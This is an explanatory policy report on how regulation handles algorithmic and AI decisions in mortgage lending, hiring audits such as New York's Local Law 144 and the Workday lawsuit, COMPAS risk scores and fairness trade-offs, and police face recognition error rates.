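*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when lenders switch to machine learning, using linked application and repayment records for 9.4 million US mortgages made from 2009 to 2013. It compared how well a traditional statistical model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind within three years. Both models were fitted to 70% of the loans and tested on the rest. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers who default as riskier than those who don't, was 0.857 for the traditional model and 0.863 for the random forest.

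Better predictions make some borrowers look safer and others riskier than before. Black and Hispanic borrowers were more likely than white and Asian borrowers to look riskier. The researchers then used each model to simulate a competitive market in which lenders choose whom to approve and what interest rate to charge. Interest rates in the table are averages for approved borrowers, in percentage points above or below the market average.

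| Group | Approved, traditional model | Approved, machine learning | Interest rate, traditional model | Interest rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

Approvals rise in every group, with the largest increase among Black applicants. But the average interest rate rises for Black and Hispanic borrowers while it falls for white and Asian borrowers. Some of the increase comes from lending to riskier applicants the old model would have refused. Among Black and Hispanic borrowers approved under both models, the average interest rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points.

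The new model would do better under an error limit. It would also do better under a review of approvals alone, because the gap between white and Black approval rates shrinks from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points. A review of prices could count against it. Banning race as an input would change little, since adding race to the random forest raised its AUC only from 0.8634 to 0.8641. Most of the improvement came from combining facts such as income and credit score more flexibly, rather than from inferring a borrower's race. Since the July 2026 change, unequal effects of this kind no longer breach Regulation B unless the lender intends them.

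The simulation used only the 9.4 million borrowers whom lenders had approved in the cautious years after the financial crisis, so the models had no data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Thin credit files

*How Costly is Noise* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) addressed the problem of refused applicants more directly. It combined credit records for 50 million Americans with data on property, lenders and personal characteristics. Blattner and Nelson checked whether people who had failed to get a mortgage kept up with other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get mortgages, default on those other debts was closely related to default on the mortgage.

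In one study, a widely used credit score predicted default less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap, even with machine learning and hundreds of facts from each credit report.

About half of the gap came from the contents of the files. Some people have *thin files*, with few loans or a short history, and others have past defaults or only one type of loan. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no record of default. Adding payday loans did not explain it. Some groups' defaults seem inherently harder to predict, perhaps because their incomes are more exposed to recessions.

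Blattner and Nelson estimated the effect of imprecise credit scores by using the fact that US banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their service to local communities. The extra loans show how people near the usual cut-off repay, and so whether banks are normally too cautious. In their market model, making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the added approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it already makes economic sense to approve.

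These results pose problems for both approaches to regulation. An overall error limit could hide the extra errors for people with thin credit files, and a separate limit for them might be impossible for any model to meet with the available data. But under a ban on AI, a loan officer would still have to decide from the same thin file. Refusals also perpetuate the problem, because someone who cannot borrow today will have less credit history the next time they apply.

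### Language models as underwriters

A ban on an input is fairly easy to enforce for a conventional credit score, but anything in the file, including a name or an address, can affect a language model's output.

In 2024, Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 mortgage applications based on 1,000 real ones, varying the stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias almost removed the gap. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

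Newer tests use subtler signals and have mixed results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, describes a test of Google's Gemma 3 model on 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate. But the names produced different patterns of activity inside the model, and artificially amplifying the difference could reverse nearly all the decisions in some groups. The researchers could also make the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 of its roughly 12 billion parameters. A fair test result may therefore not hold after a lender or vendor adapts the model.

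In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues tested four small open models on real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. They presented each application twice, with identical finances. One version gave the income level and minority share of the applicant's own neighbourhood, and the other gave those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. This produced 8,373 pairs in five states.

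Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to live in white neighbourhoods. Instructions to be fair did not reliably narrow the gap. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

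The fourth model, Mistral, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it cited the uninformative reason "other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white ones. A finance-trained version of Llama cited some applicants' credit history as a reason for refusal, more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. A bank that copied this into a refusal notice would be giving a false reason, as Massachusetts accused Earnest of doing. An audit that counted only approvals would have missed both problems.

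The study probably overstates the danger in an ordinary bank. A lender has no good reason to put a neighbourhood's minority share in the prompt, and the applications lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a prompt format that did not match the models' training and did not test the larger models that banks are more likely to buy. Since lenders had refused every applicant, nobody knows which of the models' decisions were wrong.

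Removing the neighbourhood would still leave other clues. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, asked models which deposits in a bank statement might come from abroad. In one experiment, changing the sender's name from English to non-English raised the share of deposits marked as foreign by an average of 64.9 percentage points, though a name doesn't show where money came from. A lender cannot easily ban names as an input, because the agent has to read the bank statement.

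### Why lending is easier to supervise

Lenders try to predict repayment, a clear outcome that they already record. US lenders reported about 10 million home loan applications in 2023, enough to test a widely used score even on small groups. A bank that approves too many bad loans also loses its own money, so it has a reason to check its models even without a legal limit on errors.

Supervisors can also examine banks' internal operations, a power few regulators of hiring or school admissions have over the organizations they oversee. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, June 2026) relayed a Reuters report that supervisors had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes questions, document requests and risk tiers that the state agencies' umbrella group published in September. Those agencies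 supervise about 79% of US banks. Lenders that are not banks receive less of this scrutiny. Many banks may also rely on the same score, so a single fault in it can affect applicants at all of them.

Supervision is weakest for people whom lenders wrongly refuse, because bank examiners worry more about loans that go bad. Selective labels are less of an obstacle in lending than in bail, since a regulator could check how refused applicants handle their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. This check wouldn't work for people who have no other debts, many of whom have the thin files for which credit scores are least accurate.

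## What has regulation of hiring tools shown?

Employers often have no record of their staff's work as clear as a lender's record of repayments. They can, however, count how many people of each sex and race their hiring software favours. New York City, the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software, made employers publish those counts. It did not ban the software or limit its errors.

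### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It forbids employers in the city from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

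The law covers a tool only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and gives experience and references 30% each, but not if each gets a third, although the employer may reject almost the same people either way. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them.

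The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

That ratio is the threshold in the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline that US federal agencies have long used. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78. The guideline is a rule of thumb, and courts can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8, or find none when it is below.

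Local Law 144 requires a test but does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and comply fully, though it may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The law is therefore closer to a management-based rule than to a performance standard.

A different test applies to tools that give each applicant a score. The auditor counts how many members of each group score above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's, but the published audit would not show this.

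### Why a useless tool can pass

As in lending, an impact ratio cannot show which rejections were mistakes. The table compares two invented tools that screen 600 men and 400 women. In this pool, 180 men (30%) and 84 women (21%) would do the job well.

| | Coin toss | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 300 (50%) | 180 (30%) |
| Women advanced | 200 (50%) | 84 (21%) |
| Women's impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 |
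| Suitable applicants rejected | 132 | 0 |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 368 | 0 |

A regulator who saw only the impact ratios would prefer the coin toss to the perfect predictor, because the coin toss has an ideal ratio and the predictor's falls below four-fifths. But the coin toss gets half of its decisions wrong. No perfect predictor exists, and a low ratio is still a good reason to ask whether a tool measures the right thing.

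Some real audits have come close to this. The law permits test data when there are too few real applicants for a meaningful calculation, and 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used such data. In at least one of these audits, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator.

Researchers call a hiring tool *valid* if its scores predict job performance. Under federal law, an employer usually has to show that a selection method is valid only when defending it against a claim of disparate impact. An employer whose tool rejects applicants at random, at equal rates across groups, would therefore usually not have to show that it is valid.

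Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster, found an example of invalid measurement when they tested software from Retorio, a Munich company, that estimated applicants' personalities from video. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that adding a bookshelf to the background improved an applicant's scores, and that putting on glasses also changed them. Retorio responded that such things influence human interviewers too. That may be true, but it is not evidence that either the interviewers or the software can pick good workers.

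An impact ratio would detect the bookshelf effect only if some groups had more bookshelves than others. A limit on errors would catch it better, but the employer would first need a trustworthy measure of performance. Sales figures exist for some jobs, but for many others the best available record is a manager's rating, which can reflect the manager's prejudices. There is also no rating for the people the tool rejected.

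### What the published audits contain

The audits are weak even as measurements of group differences. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports.

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the example above also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, it would have advanced 40 women out of 150, and the impact ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If all 50 were women it advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants of unknown race or sex are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups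 as the others, the share fell to 28%.

An auditor can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company's audit may include little or no data from that company. Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

Despite these gaps, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), counted 386 ratios in 13 different audit reports and found only nine below 0.8. The figures are not directly comparable, because the newer study counted an audit if even one of its many ratios was low.

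Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish good results and hide bad ones. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so an employer's lawyers may reasonably decide that a city fine is the smaller risk.

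### Who complied, and who checked

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might use one without giving it enough weight to be covered, or might have sent its notices by email. The researchers call this *null compliance*, meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

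The city did little to find out more. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to complain. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had found one problem in its review of the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

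Still, the law changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools, although the city had not yet taken action against anyone. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The duty to publish worked like a ban for these employers, though they did not necessarily have the worst tools.

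Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes state bills meant to close the main gap by covering tools even when a human manager has more influence over the decision. The bills would also let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

### The European ban and video interviews

The EU has banned one use of AI in hiring. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work also covers job applicants, so an employer may not use software to judge from an applicant's face or tone of voice whether she is nervous or enthusiastic, whatever the software's accuracy or impact ratios.

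The ban covers less of the market than it seems to. The Commission limits it to biometric data, so software that scores the transcript of an interview appears to fall outside it. Software like Retorio's, which estimated personality traits such as conscientiousness, might also fall outside it, unless it inferred those traits from emotions. The bookshelf problem could therefore persist under a ban that many people would expect to cover it.

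Much of the industry had also changed its practices before the law required it. HireVue, a large American vendor of video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments, four years before the EU's ban applied. A privacy group had complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue said that language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis added little. It kept selling interview assessments based on what applicants say.

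Recruitment software that avoids the ban will still have to meet the AI Act's accuracy duty from December 2027. That duty could require the test of validity that New York left out, but this depends largely on how the provider describes the tool. A tool whose stated purpose is to estimate how human observers would rate someone's personality could do that accurately and still be useless for predicting who will work well. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), written with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Punzi and colleagues argue that a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model must meet the Act's duties but may not be able to get the technical information it needs to show that it does.

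### Suing the vendor

A third option is liability, where whoever discriminates may have to pay damages, but the law doesn't ban any tool or set an error limit in advance. The leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, could decide whether software suppliers can be liable as well as employers.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its hiring software and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim proceed. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact has not ended the case, because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991 and private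 plaintiffs can still rely on it.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim of age discrimination. Workday had argued that its tools affect applicants differently at each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the court rejected this argument because using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people was itself a common policy. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs had only a "low bar" to clear at that stage.

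In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply even to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let stand a claim that the software can screen out disabled people based on signs such as gaps in their employment history. Workday replied that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

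In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings, which argue largely that the plaintiffs lack evidence. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people in the age group. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data contain no ages. It also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had switched on one of the disputed features, which 112 employers had and nearly 500 had not.

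The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminates. After almost four years, the parties still disagree about whom the tool assessed, which a law requiring records could settle in advance. As with New York's audits, a claim of this kind depends on showing a difference between groups, so it cannot help an applicant whom a bad tool rejected for no reason.

### State rules

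American states have mostly adapted discrimination law to AI instead of banning its use in hiring or limiting its error rates. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls it the strictest rule on employers' liability in any state.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion or dismissal. It requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. It also contains a narrow ban on using postal codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait.

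California's civil rights regulator took a similar approach in rules in effect since October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and courts can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. This gives companies a reason to test without requiring a particular result. The record-keeping duty also addresses the problem in the Workday case, at least for future applicants.

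Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required impact assessments and a chance to appeal. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

Rules against automated dismissal come closer to a ban. In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying it was too broad. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the bill would have guaranteed a human reviewer, who could still make the wrong decision.

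### Language models that read CVs

Employers can now ask a chatbot to rank CVs, so researchers have tested language models by changing only the applicant's name, with mixed results. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington compared more than 500 CVs with more than 500 job descriptions, using three open models that measure how similar two texts are. The models favoured names typical of white people in 85% of cases, and women's names in only 11%. In 2025 David Rozado asked 22 chat models to choose one CV from each pair, where one had a male name and the other a female name, and the models favoured the women.

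Newer models have overtaken most of those in both tests, so neither result describes what an employer would buy today. But the results show that a finding about one model, or one way of using it, may not hold for another. The models Rozado tested also tended to pick whichever CV came first in the prompt. If the order is random, this makes the choice partly a matter of chance without lowering any group's impact ratio.

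Human recruiters are also biased. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to large US companies and reported in 2022 that applications with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to get a reply than those with distinctively white names. Local Law 144 doesn't require audits of human recruiters, so an applicant who asks for a human decision cannot compare the recruiter's bias with the tool's.

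### AI interviewers

The best evidence that AI can improve hiring comes from *Voice AI in Firms*, a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025). They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that had built an AI voice agent to interview applicants. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level customer service postings in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). After an initial screening, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and a standardised test before deciding whom to hire.

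Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by humans, 18% more likely to start work, and 17% more likely to still be employed after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would lead to worse results. Because starts and retention rose by nearly the same proportion, people hired after AI interviews seem to have stayed for a month about as often as the others. The firm filled more jobs without a visible loss of quality, though lasting 30 days is a crude measure of how well someone works.

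Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, applicants found the AI less natural than a human, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews as those done by humans. The results also come from one firm, one country and one type of job, which largely involves speaking clearly on the phone, so they might differ for jobs such as surgeon or head teacher.

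The AI in this experiment gathered information but did not decide whom to hire. A rule against solely automated hiring decisions would therefore preserve the gains, and so would the EU's ban, as long as the agent does not infer emotions from applicants' voices. A domain ban that kept AI from having any influence on hiring decisions would eliminate the gains. Local Law 144 might not apply to the AI interviewer, because an agent can ask questions and pass on the answers without producing a score.

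## What has the record in criminal justice shown?

American courts have mostly allowed AI risk scores, with warnings about their limits. Several cities banned their police from using face recognition, but lawmakers later relaxed some of the bans and police found ways around others.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on the person's criminal file and an interview. In 2016 ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did next. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and any new arrest within two years as reoffending.

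| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% |

COMPAS became notorious for its racial gap in false positives, but its false negatives also favoured white defendants. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have had a low score.

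The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the newer brand name equivant, argued that a score meant about the same for both racial groups, since roughly six in ten flagged defendants in each group reoffended. ProPublica answered that this may satisfy judges, who want to know how far to trust a score, but that it looks very different to defendants who are wrongly flagged.

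The journalists had also made a mistake in building their data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, so the racial gap that the journalists reported remains. But the mistake inflated the company's preferred measure, the share of all flagged defendants who reoffended. With the corrected reoffending rate and the same error rates, that share would have been about 52% instead of 61%.

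### Why the two sides could both be right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that the two measures of fairness conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs only the definitions of the measures. Let *p* be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

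Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups. The last two terms then multiply to 0.4 in both. In a group where 50% reoffend, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the false positive rate is 40%. In a group where 30% reoffend, p/(1 − p) is about 0.43, so the false positive rate is about 17%. This gap can arise even if nobody designed the tool to treat the groups differently.

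A law could instead require equal error rates. The last column of this table shows one way to comply, which is to make the tool worse for the second group.

| Per 1,000 people | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 30% base rate, equal PPV | Group with a 30% base rate, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 | 280 |
| Reoffenders missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
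| PPV | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% | 40% |

This satisfies the law by wrongly flagging another 160 people, but it helps nobody in the first group. Raising the cut-off for the first group would reduce its wrongful flags, but more of its reoffenders would go free. Courts would also have to apply different cut-offs to people of different races, which American constitutional law makes very difficult. A lawmaker's choice of which measure to fix therefore determines who bears the errors.

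Some critics of ProPublica thought its cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found that large gaps in error rates remained at the higher cut-off they preferred. Better prediction shrinks the gap. If PPV rose to 0.9 and FNR fell to 0.1, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 4%. A perfect tool would have no gap, but COMPAS is a long way from perfect.

The conflict also depends on what the data measure. The Broward County figures count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects police behaviour, and equal PPV could conceal bias. The harm from a false positive also depends on how the court responds to it. Detaining someone because of a wrong flag is much worse than sending them a reminder of their court date.

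### Loomis and the written warnings

In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court considered whether a judge could use COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation.

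Loomis argued that the company's trade secrets kept him from checking the score's accuracy, that he was being judged by the behaviour of a group, and that the score took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence without the score.

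Any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must list these limits and add five warnings:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals
- some studies have asked whether the scores wrongly rate minority offenders as riskier
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- it was designed for decisions by the prison and probation service, not for sentencing

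Because of the fourth point, a performance standard would have kept COMPAS out of Wisconsin's courtrooms until somebody did the test. The Wisconsin Supreme Court instead left each judge to allow for the missing evidence, without figures showing how much to allow.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court also accepted sex as an input, reasoning that a tool that ignored it would misclassify both men and women. US law bars lenders from counting an applicant's sex against them, even if it predicts default. Loomis had based his claim on due process. An equal protection claim, which he did not make, might have been stronger.

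A rule that lets a score inform a decision without determining it is hard to enforce. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin points out that a high score will, all else being equal, make a minimum sentence much less likely, regardless of any warnings. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. If that is true, the score was useless in his case, but an appeal court has almost no way to check, because a judge can nearly always list other reasons for a sentence.

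### Does the score beat a person?

The best-known evidence for using AI in bail decisions comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model on past cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail before trial. In the simulations, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

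To deal with selective labels, the researchers relied on the city assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the people a lenient judge released, whose behaviour is on record, and used the model to pick which of them to jail as well, until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's. If the people still free commit less crime than those the stricter judge released, the model's choices are better.

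That comparison is persuasive, but the headline figures also rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved. "Crime" in the main results means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider, though the researchers also found reductions in other categories, including violent crime. The simulation also assumes that the court follows the model's ranking, but real judges often depart from risk scores. If even half of the estimated reduction in jailing is achievable, a ban on such models keeps about a fifth of current pretrial detainees in jail with no benefit to public safety.

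COMPAS looks much less impressive. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of Broward County defendants and guessed who would reoffend. They were right 63% of the time individually and 67% when the researchers pooled their answers, while COMPAS was right 65% of the time (Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, 2018). A simple formula using only age and number of past convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which the researchers said used 137 facts. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of those facts are used to assess an offender's needs and do not affect the risk score, which may be true but doesn't explain why two facts are enough to match COMPAS.

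The lay people had unusually favourable conditions. They saw only a few relevant facts, and after each guess they learned whether it was right, which judges seldom do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with similar results and then varied the conditions. One task was to predict whether defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, as only 11% were. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, and people were right 83% of the time with feedback. Without feedback, people were right 60% of the time, because they kept overestimating the risk even after the researchers told them the base rate.

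That 89% accuracy would be useless as an error limit, because a rule that predicts no violence from anyone matches it. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well people and algorithms ranked offenders by risk. When people were given ten extra facts about each offender in one set, the half they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to custody, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for an established risk tool and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model.

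*Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* gives a practical reason to care about this difference. People naturally assume that someone who was recently violent will probably be violent again, but most such people are not. A sound risk score can correct that assumption and get someone released. But whether a tool met a human parity standard would depend heavily on which prediction the regulator tested and how. COMPAS predicted reoffending in general about as well as online volunteers did, whether or not the volunteers received feedback. It predicted violent crime better than they did in both conditions, and by a much wider margin when they received no feedback. Neither study tested judges.

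### How many alerts are false?

Police use face recognition in two main ways. In a live search, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In a retrospective search, an officer submits an image, such as a still from a shop's security camera, and the software looks for similar faces in a database of mugshots or driving licence photos.

Suppose live cameras scan 50,000 people, five of whom are on a watchlist. The system recognises 90% of the people on the watchlist, so it finds four or five of them. If it raises one false alert per 1,000 faces, police get about 50 false alerts, and only one alert in twelve is correct. If it raises one per 10,000, they get about five false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts are correct.

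| False alerts per face scanned | False alerts among 50,000 people | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 8% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 8 | 35% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 47% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 1 | 84% |

Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured the false-alert rates of 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 60,000 in 2023, when it tested the live facial recognition system used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The system recognised 89% of the people it should have. The first rate was for a watchlist of 10,000 people and the second for a watchlist of 1,000. The rate rises with the size of the list because each extra face is another chance of a false match. A legal limit on false alerts would therefore have to specify the size of the watchlist, or police could meet the limit in a test and exceed it on the street by adding names.

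Results in use have been better than the test suggested. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and reported 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. Eight of the ten involved Black people, but ten cases are too few to measure a bias precisely. The force's count includes only the mistakes that officers noticed, and it cannot include wanted people whom the cameras missed.

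The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting those forces used, but at lower settings the live system made more false matches for Black people. The laboratory also tested a different system, which British forces use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database, and found much larger differences. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

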